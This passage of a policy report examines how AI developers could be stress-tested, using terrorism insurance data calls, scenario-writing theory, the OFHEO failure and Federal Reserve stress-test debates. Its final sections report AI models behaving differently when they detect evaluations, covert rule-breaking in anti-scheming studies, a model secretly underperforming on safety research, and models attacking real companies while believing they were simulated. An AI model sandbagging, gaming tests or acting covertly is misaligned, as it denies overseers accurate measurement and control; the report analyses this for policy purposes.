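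Treasury is less sure about "captives", insurers that companies own to insure themselves. It believes that a significant majority of those it covers respond, but has no good public records to check this against. Captives account for $4.7 billion, or nearly a third, of the Ashburn losses.

The essay gives the cost as $4 million to $7 million a year, which covers the federal government's spending on the whole terrorism programme. The data call alone should cost less, though insurers also spend their own time on it. An AI version would need people who understand both AI and insurance, but even at several times the price it would be cheap compared with the other tests in this report.

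The largest loss in the essay, more than $240 billion, comes from a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that releases a lot of radioactive material. This figure probably didn't come from the data call, because the U.S. Treasury's 2024 report put the modelling of attacks on nuclear plants in a separate section from the insurers' answers. It is well above the programme's yearly cap of $100 billion, beyond which neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay. An AI catastrophe of that size would leave most of the victims' losses uncovered, even if the programme applied to it.

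### The theory in *Dark Speculation*

An earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, *Dark Speculation* (2025), sets out a theory of such exercises. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who study only the past assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

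Writing scenarios reduces the number of catastrophes that no one has imagined. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway during the morning rush hour. The scenario has several steps, so it also shows where someone could have intervened, for instance by monitoring what people ask the AI model to design.

An agency would write a story like this and send it to underwriters, the people at insurance companies who decide which risks to cover and at what price. The underwriters would estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The agency would add their estimates to those for past catastrophes, publish the result and start on another story. It would stop when another round no longer seemed worth the money.

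The mathematics comes from insurance. Total losses follow a "compound Poisson process":

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z₍N(t)₎

Here X(t) is the total loss over t years, N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and the average loss from each is ξ (xi). The expected loss is therefore λ × ξ a year. If a catastrophe happens once in 50 years on average and costs $40 billion, the expected loss is $0.8 billion a year. The paper's full model also includes slow, steady losses, but these are deliberately left out of its estimate of catastrophe risk.

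The "process-knowable risk estimate" adds up λ × ξ for all the catastrophes people have observed or imagined. An "unspeculative" analyst counts everything that has happened but only a fraction, π (pi), of the imagined risk. For each imagined catastrophe, this analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ.

In the invented example below, π is 25%.

| Catastrophe | Happened before? | Average rate | Average loss ($bn) | Expected loss a year ($bn) | Unspeculative analyst's figure ($bn) |
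|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long cloud outage | Yes | Once in 5 years | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals | No | Once in 50 years | 40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| AI agents cause a run on several banks | No | Once in 200 years | 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 2.80 | 1.45 |

The analyst who does not speculate misses $1.35 billion a year, nearly half of the total. According to the paper, this analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year, which matters to an insurer or government that must have the money ready.

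However, this comparison takes the underwriters' estimates as the standard. If they overestimated the probability of both imagined catastrophes by a factor of four, the true expected loss from the two would be $0.45 billion a year instead of $1.8 billion, and the true total would be $1.45 billion, the same as the unspeculative analyst's figure. The formula measures the gap between the two estimates, and the higher one is more accurate only if the underwriters are reasonably good at estimating such losses. The paper allows for errors in the loss estimates, but in that part of the model it assumes that they average out to zero.

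### Can underwriters judge these risks?

The theory treats scenario writing and underwriting as independent. This is the paper's main protection against alarmism, because underwriters who did not write a frightening scenario are free to call it extremely unlikely. The two jobs are at least formally separate in the terrorism data call, where Treasury writes the scenario and insurers only respond to it.

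Writing the scenario and estimating its cost would be harder to separate for AI. Underwriters know little about how a frontier model might go wrong, so they would probably ask the same developers and researchers who had advised the scenario writers. If all of these people shared a mistake, giving the two jobs to different organisations wouldn't expose it. An insurer that hopes for federal support also has a reason to overstate the losses, although any one company would gain little from this because reporting is anonymous.

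The paper's argument about alarmism also assumes that underwriters make smaller errors about the frequency of larger catastrophes. That seems optimistic, since they have the least experience with the largest ones.

Some evidence favours the underwriters. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government report at the time put it at one in every 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an incident every 4 years and the government's implies one every 200 years. The insurers were roughly right. But Trout works for a company that insures AI, and this is a single example from a technology that changed much more slowly than AI. Unlike the nuclear insurers, insurers answering a data call would not lose money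 if their estimates were wrong.

The calculation makes other assumptions that scenario writers could easily break. For example, scenarios must not overlap. If one has criminals attacking hospitals with a stolen model and another has terrorists attacking hospitals with a freely downloadable one, underwriters might count some of the risk twice. The paper also acknowledges that a misaligned AI system might favour harms nobody has written about, because people would be watching for the others. Writing a scenario could then make the event it describes less likely and a different one more likely.

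### Losses without likelihoods

In its existing data call, Treasury asks insurers what the Ashburn attack would cost but not how likely it is, and the theory requires both. For the attack on hospitals in the table above, Treasury would collect the $40 billion cost but not the rate of once in 50 years, so nobody could work out the expected loss.

This weakens one of the essay's main arguments. Carpenter and colleagues expect an AI data call to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriting discipline would give less weight to implausible catastrophes. But the current form requires insurers to assume that the plane has exploded. They can report that the damage would be smaller than people fear, but the form has no place to say that the scenario itself is implausible.

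Treasury could add a question about likelihood, but to be useful, the question would have to describe a broader class of events, such as any attack that disables a major cloud provider for at least three days. The exact coordinates and date help insurers look up which buildings and workers they cover, but the chance that terrorists blow up a cargo jet at that place on that day is practically zero.

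Treasury does use probabilities in separate work on cyber risk. It built artificial portfolios from policy data in the data call and used a modelling tool to simulate attacks on them 10,000 times. One attack was a ransomware worm that spreads through a widely used operating system. The estimated average loss for 61 insurers together was $239 million a year, with a 1% chance of losing at least $3.3 billion in a year and a 0.1% chance of losing at least $49.2 billion.

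This is close to what *Dark Speculation* calls for, except that the likelihoods come from software instead of from underwriters thinking about a story. There is no thousand-year record of ransomware losses, so the last figure depends heavily on the tool's assumptions, and an AI version would have even less history to draw on.

### Catastrophes that spread

Terrorism scenarios are usually local. The Ashburn attack damages one district and one provider's American service, and everything is working again within a week. An AI catastrophe might affect many countries at once or set off further disasters. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, warned in a comment to Treasury in May that one software flaw found by AI could hit thousands of organisations at the same time, and that private insurers cannot spread such a risk (FDD, 2026).

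Cascades are also a problem for the mathematics, because the compound Poisson formula treats catastrophes as independent. Suppose two catastrophes each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year and each cost $50 billion. If they are independent, both happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If the first sets off half of the occurrences of the second, both happen in the same year about once in 200 years. The expected loss is $1 billion a year either way, but a $100 billion loss in one year becomes 50 times as likely. *Dark Speculation* recognises this and says that a modified model could allow for it. Underwriters would then also have to estimate how often one disaster leads to another, which is harder than estimating either alone.

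In the essay, Carpenter and colleagues reply that what insurers learn from one catastrophe carries over to others, whether or not AI is involved. This is convincing for many scenarios. A hospital that loses its records for three days loses about as much money whether a person or a model wrote the malware, so an insurer can estimate the cost without knowing anything about AI. The reply is less convincing for loss of control over an AI system, where the damage might depend on what the system did next and whether anyone could stop it.

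They also argue that nobody can know whether the method works until someone tries it, and that any serious policy on frontier AI would have to grow with the technology. At a few million dollars a year, a trial seems worthwhile even if it fails. Their comparison with terrorism is weaker. People regarded terrorism as uninsurable in autumn 2001 and a thriving market exists today, but the programme had been running for about fourteen years before the first data call. The duty to offer cover and the promise of federal money probably did far more than the scenarios to bring insurers back.

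### Harm that nobody has insured

The data call measures what insurance would pay, which can be a small part of the harm. According to an estimate that Treasury cites, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack did about $4 billion of damage worldwide, and insurers covered about $60 million (1.5%) of it. The gap could be just as wide for deaths. The Ashburn form counts people killed at work through workers' compensation and leaves out lawsuits, so a pandemic that mostly killed retired people would add little to the losses reported in a similar exercise.

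The authors answer, in part, that the stories would be valuable even without good loss figures because they would prompt people to think about countermeasures. That is true, but governments can get stories from war games without involving insurers. A better remedy would be to ask for the total economic damage as well as the insured part. Treasury has already estimated both in some of its cyber modelling, and economists and public health experts could estimate the harms that insurers have no records of.

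Insurers are reducing the share of AI losses they would pay. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies. State regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. One insurer excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A few specialists sell AI cover, but they generally limit it to between $25 million and $50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks.

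CSIS gives several reasons for this retreat. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They also have no typical claim to base a price on. False statements by a chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

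These exclusions could make the results of an AI data call misleading. Suppose insurers report one year that a catastrophe would cost them $20 billion, and then half of them exclude AI. The next year, they might report $10 billion, even though the catastrophe would do just as much damage. Treasury could avoid this by telling insurers to ignore their AI exclusions, much as the Ashburn form states that the infrastructure exclusion doesn't apply. But insurers that no longer cover AI would have little reason to become good at estimating its costs.

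The exercise might even speed up insurers' retreat. Trout supports scenario modelling because it alerts insurers to dangers they would otherwise overlook, but he expects them to respond by writing new exclusions. The largest AI companies would then insure themselves through captives, and smaller ones would go without cover or pay very high prices. He would prefer AI companies to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would have reason to check how careful each member is. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest AI losses.

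However, a backstop like the terrorism programme might not suit AI. In its comment, FDD points out that Congress designed the programme to restore cover that insurers had withdrawn, whereas insurers still sell cyber cover but could face too many claims at once. AI insurance may soon have both problems.

### How Treasury could start

The terrorism programme can't cover every AI catastrophe under current law. The law defines an act of terrorism as something people do to coerce the public or the government, which excludes accidents and AI systems acting alone. Some deliberate cyberattacks might not count either because, as the GAO notes, they may not be violent or dangerous enough. A data call about AI accidents would therefore probably need a new law.

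Congress could conveniently pass one when it considers extending the programme, which expires at the end of 2027. By June 2026, both chambers had bills to extend it to 2034, and a House committee had approved the House version by 51 votes to 2. Treasury could also try the idea sooner by making AI part of a terrorism scenario. In the 2027 form, it could describe terrorists using a stolen model to find a flaw in hospital software. It could name the software so that every insurer prices the same attack, and ask insurers how often they expect an attack of that size.

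## Who should write the scenarios, and how soon would they be out of date?

Treasury can write its terrorism scenarios fairly easily, because the damage a cargo jet full of fuel can do is about the same from one year to the next. Whoever writes an AI scenario has to know what models can do now and what they will soon be able to do, and most of the people who know that work for the companies that would be tested.

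### Five possible authors

| Author | What it knows | What it may hide or exaggerate | How quickly it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Every company's filings and incidents, including weaknesses they share | Risks it missed before; it may prefer disasters it has the money and powers to handle | Weeks if it has the powers, years if each change needs a new rule |
| Independent panel | Research from several fields, but few company secrets | Members may favour the dangers they study, or spare companies they hope to work for | Months, since members have other jobs |
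| Intelligence agencies | What hostile states and criminals are attempting | Their sources and their own hacking methods; they may overstate foreign threats | Days for a secret warning, much longer for anything public |
| Companies | Unreleased models and near misses | Weaknesses in their own products | Days |
| Public process | Problems that customers, academics and local utilities notice | Whatever the best-organised commenters want | Several months a round |

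An independent panel, like the one in Mengesha's registry, looks like the safest choice, except that its members would need access to unreleased models to write scenarios that aren't already out of date. To get that access, they would probably have to sign agreements that let the companies limit what they write.

Intelligence agencies would be most useful for describing attackers, as they already do for nuclear plants. But an agency that uses a software flaw to spy on another country would hesitate to put that flaw in a scenario for five companies to read. Agencies would also have less to offer on accidents, such as a model escaping through a configuration mistake, because these involve no foreign sponsor for them to watch.

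The companies know the most, but Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why that isn't enough. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which the independent evaluator METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but anyone who based a scenario on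 it would have assumed slower research than the private version described.

A regulator seems the best choice to make the final decision on the scenarios, because it can compare all the companies and require them to respond. It would need secret evidence from the agencies and unreleased results from the companies. But a regulator can also be the slowest of the five candidates, as the supervisor of two American mortgage companies was.

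### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee them for investors. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two companies and told it to design a stress test, which took almost a decade. When the test began in 2002, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded in a paper for Fannie Mae that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

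By the figures they reported, both companies easily passed the test in all 24 quarters it was in force, the last of which ended in June 2008. That September, the government declared them insolvent and took control. The rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. In OFHEO's scenario, house prices fell by 11% from peak to trough, but the real fall was 18%. The scenario copied the path of prices in Texas and three neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. It also had prices rising by 2% over the first two and a half years, when new loans are at growing risk of default.

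OFHEO built its statistical model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In the older data, a borrower who put down less than 10% of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted.

Frame and colleagues then worked out when a better test would have shown that the companies needed more capital than the legal minimum for these loans.

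| Model | House prices in the scenario | First sign of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's 11% fall | July–September 2008 |
| OFHEO's original | The real fall | October–December 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | OFHEO's 11% fall | October–December 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with credit scores, local unemployment and other data added | OFHEO's 11% fall | Late 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with the same added data | The real fall | Second half of 2006 |

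Fixing either the old model or the mild scenario would have brought the warning forward by about nine months, and fixing both by almost two years. But nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall, so OFHEO could not have run the test in the last row. Frame and colleagues don't think that a scenario milder than reality proves a test was flawed, because a scenario severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it saves. They mainly blame the failure to update the model, which OFHEO could have avoided with data available at the time.

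The law made the test difficult to update. It required OFHEO to make the test public and specific enough for anyone with the data to apply it, so the agency published every equation and parameter, and any material change would have been an administrative ordeal. Politics probably discouraged updates too. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO needed Congress to approve its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, the agency's initial 2005 budget required that its director be replaced before it received the money.

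Another gap was that the test covered only loans the companies already held, while more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The GAO had advised against including future loans, calling guesses about them "inherently speculative". A test of an AI developer that covered only its released models would have the same problem, since the next model may cause the disaster. A supervisor could tell every developer to assume that it has a model somewhat better than its best. That assumption would be speculative, as developers would presumably point out, but leaving out the next model is also a guess about the future.

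### How fast AI is moving

OFHEO's model took years to go badly wrong, but an AI scenario could do so in months because models are improving quickly and at an increasing pace. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

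Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with the research.

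These numbers are uncertain, and outsiders can't check them properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. But hacking is probably closer to those tasks than most jobs are, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked.

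The chairs who drafted the EU Code recommended a review every two years. If that was frequent enough at the old pace of progress, the equivalent interval is about 17 months at 1.4 times that pace, less than 13 months at 1.9 times and less than nine at 2.8 times. Even these intervals may soon be too long, because Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. No review cycle would cope with the naive extrapolation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but writes in her own name.

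Better forecasts would help, but recent ones have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. METR also measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's early 2026 update, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year. If models could do one-hour tasks when a scenario was written, its author would have expected 11-hour tasks two years later at the old rate, and 100-hour tasks at the new one. The post predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate suggests the opposite so far, at least for Anthropic.

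Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the speed of research. The company's assessment of "not yet by a factor of 2" lasted about three months. In early November, it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, although Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

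### Which parts of a scenario age

Some parts of a scenario don't depend on the latest model. In the invented attack on water companies described earlier, those parts would stay current much longer than the rest.

| Part of the scenario | A year later | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four criminals with ordinary skills | Probably out of date | One person with less skill may be enough |
| A subscription under false names | Possibly out of date | If a downloadable model is as good, there is no account to close |
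| Three weeks to find the flaw | Probably out of date | A better model may need only days |
| A quarter of attackers strike before the companies repair the software | Out of date, in either direction | Defenders get better models too |
| 200 companies share the same software | Still good | Utilities replace their systems slowly |
| The attack comes on a Friday night | Still good | Fewer people are at work |
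| Five days without water | Mostly still good | It depends on spare parts, water tankers and staff who can work the pumps by hand |

Outdated details in a scenario can change the test's result. Suppose the provider reviews suspicious accounts once a week. It gets three chances to catch the criminals if their attack takes three weeks. If a better model lets them finish in two days, the attack will be over before the next review about five times in seven. Weekly reviews would no longer be adequate, but the provider would still do well in last year's test.

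### Ways to keep up

The table suggests one remedy, to describe the harm and leave the technical route open. A scenario such as "Criminals using AI lock 40 water companies out of their pumps on a Friday night" could remain usable for years. It would be enough to test who warns whom and how soon the water supply is restored. However, it could not test whether the provider could have caught the criminals, and a provider that could choose the route would be tempted to imagine a slow attacker. The supervisor would still have to set the attackers' speed and skill. It could put these details in a short annex and revise them often, as the NRC's staff do with the secret details of their design basis threat.

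Revising the scenarios on a fixed cycle would be easy to plan for, but the supervisor would always be somewhat behind. Revising them after each major model would be hard to keep up with. If five developers each released three a year, a new version would be due about every three and a half weeks, and companies would be responding to one version while the supervisor wrote the next. Waiting for a release would also be too late for a model that is dangerous inside the company first. A yearly revision, plus an extra one whenever tests show that a model, released or not, makes one of the annex's figures wrong, would be more manageable. In the water scenario, such a test might show that a new model finds the flaw in two days.

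Supervisors could also add surprises. Two hours into an exercise, they might reveal that the criminals have a second flaw, or that the provider's list of emergency contacts is a year old. This tests whether people can adapt, which matters more when nobody can predict the next attack, and it makes advance knowledge of the scenario less useful. Surprises only work in live exercises, because a company with a month to write its answer can't really be surprised. They also come from the scenario's authors, who can't include a danger they haven't thought of.

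Requiring each company to add scenarios of its own would help with that, but a company might leave out whatever worried its researchers most. One check, suggested by Anthropic's August report, is to let outsiders read the private evidence and add what the company omitted. METR's team at Anthropic, equivalent to only about two and a half full-time people, still reached a higher estimate than the company had published. But Anthropic could redact the report, so METR could give the public its conclusion without most of the reasons. A supervisor would need the right to use the evidence in a scenario, even if it could not publish the evidence.

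### The Federal Reserve asks the public

AI is a reason to revise scenarios faster, but American bank supervisors have added a step for public comment. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), an October staff memo, recommended publishing the stress test models, the framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios for comment. It also proposed moving the date from which each test starts to 30 September, to leave time for the comments.

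The first round took more than three months and changed little. The Federal Reserve (2026) called the final scenarios, published on 4 February, "substantially similar" to the draft, though FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports several changes based on the comments and newer data.

The rules the board approved in September 2026 make the arrangement permanent for both the scenarios and major changes to the models. According to 鲍, the Federal Reserve expects the new rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements with little effect on their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count.

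The banks' associations argue that public participation makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan their capital. They have an obvious interest, but outsiders sometimes see what a supervisor has missed. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* makes this case for academics and risk managers, and adds that supervisors have explained little about how they choose their assumptions. It also sets out the main objection, which is that banks can more easily arrange their portfolios to suit the scenarios as these become more predictable, and that firms with a lot at stake will argue over how severe the scenarios should be.

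*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) argues that the delay from sending the models out for comment would make the tests stagnate, and gives the freeze on banks' capital buffers until 2027 as an example. The freeze may turn out to be a one-off effect of changing systems. According to 鲍, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would rather stop using the "increasingly hollow" tests to set capital requirements and make them a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

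OFHEO's history only partly supports Barr. OFHEO also had to open its test to comment, but Frame and colleagues consider that requirement standard and put more of the blame on the duty to let anyone reproduce the results. The Federal Reserve is much more independent than OFHEO was, and it writes a new scenario every year. The greater risk for the Fed may be the gradual softening that Barr warned of in 2025.

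In an AI scenario, the figures for the attackers' speed and skill might be valid for a year, and three months of public comment would use up a quarter of that. The supervisor should set these figures itself, with help from intelligence agencies and developers' unreleased results. Public comment suits the parts of the scenario that change more slowly much better. Water engineers know more than any AI developer about how long a town can manage without its pumps, and a supervisor could ask them every two or three years without the answers going out of date.

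## Could a company pass without becoming safer?

A supervisor that publishes its scenario in advance, or repeats it every year, gives companies a chance to prepare for the test instead of the danger. A bank can prepare for just the scenario it expects, make itself look sound just for the day of the test, influence the examiner, or file a plan that nobody could carry out. AI developers could do the same. They also face a problem that banks don't, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

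### How banks have done it

*The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025) found that the largest American banks have cut back on loans that lose more in the test since yearly tests began. This is partly what supervisors want, because a bank with fewer risky loans is also safer in a real recession. It becomes gaming when the bank replaces those loans with risks that the scenario leaves out. Long-dated bonds are one such risk, and they helped cause the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had not yet faced the test.

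Banks can also make their accounts look safer just before the test date, which is known as window dressing. The invented bank from the start of this report had $6 billion of capital and $60 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. If it sells $5 billion of business loans on 31 December and puts the money into government bonds, its ratio rises to 6 ÷ 55, or 10.9%, until it buys the loans back in January.

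European banks appear to make their capital ratios look stronger before stress tests. *Window-dressing and portfolio similarity around the EU-wide stress tests*, by Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, found this pattern when it used confidential data to compare tested banks with similar untested ones before and after the 2021 and 2023 tests. The comparison helps separate the effect of the tests from the tidying of accounts that many banks do at the end of every year.

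The American evidence is more anecdotal. *In stress-test window-dressing, timing is everything*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that the cost of swapping shares for bonds rises by up to 0.2 percentage points each year as the fourth quarter approaches. Some traders think banks are avoiding shares ahead of the Federal Reserve's test. The article argues that American and European supervisors would have to test at exactly the same time to stop banks from exploiting the gap between their dates.

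Credit rating agencies are a well-known example of examiners that grew too close to the companies they examined. Before 2008, they helped design the mortgage securities that banks paid them to rate. Bankers knew how the rating models worked and could adjust the mix of mortgages until a security earned the top rating.

Suppose a rating model uses only the average credit score of a pool of borrowers, and borrowers with scores of 580, 680 and 780 default at rates of 15%, 4% and 1%. In a pool where everyone scores 680, 4% default. A pool split evenly between 580 and 780 has the same average score, but 8% default.

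The Federal Reserve seems to have resisted influence better. In *Bank Stress Testing*, Schneider, Strahan and Yang looked for signs that banks had captured its stress test and found that the large trading banks, which one might expect to have the most influence, faced the toughest tests. Political and regulatory connections made no detectable difference.

In the early years of the annual test, Tarullo explains, banks could also meet the pass mark partly by planning to shrink. One bank might manage this by selling loans or making fewer new ones, but if every large bank tried it at once in a crisis, buyers would be scarce and businesses would struggle to borrow. The Federal Reserve stopped accepting such plans in 2014.

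An AI developer could tune its alarms to the theft it expects in the test, or put its best engineers on call for the week of a drill. It could pay its verifier to help write the plan that the verifier will later judge. It could also file a plan that promises eight investigators who all have other jobs, and Mengesha expects some organisations to file plans like this.

### Should supervisors publish their test models?

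For years the Federal Reserve kept many details of its loss models secret, mainly to make its stress tests harder to game. In November 2025 it invited public comment on the models and proposed to make their disclosure permanent (Federal Reserve, 2025).

The argument for disclosure is mostly about fairness, since a bank can't easily show that a model is wrong without seeing it. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Federal Reserve governor Waller (2025) expects disclosure to improve accountability, build confidence in the process and bring in ideas for better models. In a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the banks' side, which had sued over the secrecy, blamed flawed and secret models for needless swings in capital requirements and for making credit scarcer and more expensive.

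The main argument against disclosing the model is that banks will choose assets whose risks it underestimates. Suppose the published model predicts that one kind of property loan will lose 6% in the scenario and another kind 5%, while a bank's own analysts expect 6% and 9%. The second kind pays more interest because it is riskier. If the bank moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second, its loss in the test falls by $0.1 billion, but its likely loss in a real recession rises by $0.3 billion.

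Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects banks to do this and to use temporary hedges, contracts that reduce losses in the test but that banks could not realistically maintain in a crisis. He points out that the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much this would lower capital. If disclosure turns out to be a mistake, the Federal Reserve can't make the models secret again unless it changes them substantially.

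Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters made a similar case in a letter summarised in FindKnowDo's *Senators Urge Fed to Rescind Stress Testing Proposals*. They compared the Fed's proposals to letting banks choose the exam questions and see the answers. They also cited OFHEO's fully public test, although Frame and colleagues blamed that test's shortcomings mainly on OFHEO's failure to update its model.

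Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, considers the worry about gaming overstated. American Banker reports that she wants to watch how banks use the new information and perhaps change the test if they abuse it. Her approach depends on the Federal Reserve acting quickly, but it now has to seek public comment on major changes to the models, so banks would see many corrections coming. Once it starts averaging results over two years, a correction will also have only half its effect in the first year.

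The same package also changed the models. Barr calculates that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion of capital. According to the proposal, a new revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on banks' own estimates of some income and costs, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic.

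The Federal Reserve (2026) chose disclosure for now when it made the changes final on 30 September, and 鲍 reports that the two rules are broadly the same as the 2025 proposals. The board also opened a further 60-day consultation on how to model banks' non-interest income. Earlier in the year, the large banks all passed again and then paid shareholders a record amount in dividends and buybacks. One would expect this whether the banks were gaming the test or simply had plenty of capital.

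An AI supervisor would have better reasons for secrecy than a bank supervisor. No formula yet turns a developer's test result into billions of dollars of required capital, so developers have a weaker claim than banks to see everything in advance. Criminals could also learn from a detailed attack scenario. The supervisor could publish the standards it uses to judge responses, keep the scenario secret until the test is over, and have a few outside experts with security clearance check its work.

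### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that its engineers had written to detect emissions tests and clean up the exhaust only during them. An AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone at the company intending it, partly because its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI and partly because many test tasks look artificial.

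Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and tasks from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models rate how likely each one was to be a test. Given a random test and a random real case, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better than people.

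*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and then tried them in more than 180 test environments. The rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. Greater awareness of being tested reduced their covert actions, and less awareness increased them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at spotting tests.

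A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort its measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it thinks they are real and in 0.5% when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 80% × 0.5% + 20% × 5%, or 1.4%. If the next model recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will measure about 0.7%. The developer could report that misbehaviour had halved, although real behaviour had not improved.

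A model could also hide its abilities, which would make a capability evaluation too reassuring. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's incidents, some models attacked real companies while convinced that they were in a simulation. A supervisor therefore can't correct test results by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse outside tests.

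All of this mainly affects tests that run the model, such as capability evaluations, attempts to get past safeguards, and trials of how an agent reacts when someone tries to shut it down. It matters much less when a supervisor tests people and procedures, because the model has no influence over how long a cloud provider takes to answer the phone or whether the staff on duty on a Saturday know who can order a shutdown. But companies are handing parts of their response to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic use models to monitor other models, so a drill that relies on those monitors is partly a test of a model.

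### When every company prepares alike

A common test can make companies more similar. *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*, by Bräuning and Fillat of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports that the portfolios of tested American banks became more than 5% more similar on average between 2011 and 2016, while those of large untested banks hardly changed. The business loans of the largest banks became more alike in their borrowers' credit ratings, industries and regions. Bräuning and Fillat attribute the change to the tests and conclude that it raises concerns about financial stability. If many banks hold the same loans, one shock can hurt them all at once.

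A 5% increase is modest, but Barr expects disclosure to make the problem worse. He warns of a "model monoculture" in which banks rely on the Federal Reserve's models, invest less in their own risk management and crowd into assets that score well in those models. American Action Forum adds that banks may push risks into less regulated markets, where they are harder for supervisors to see.

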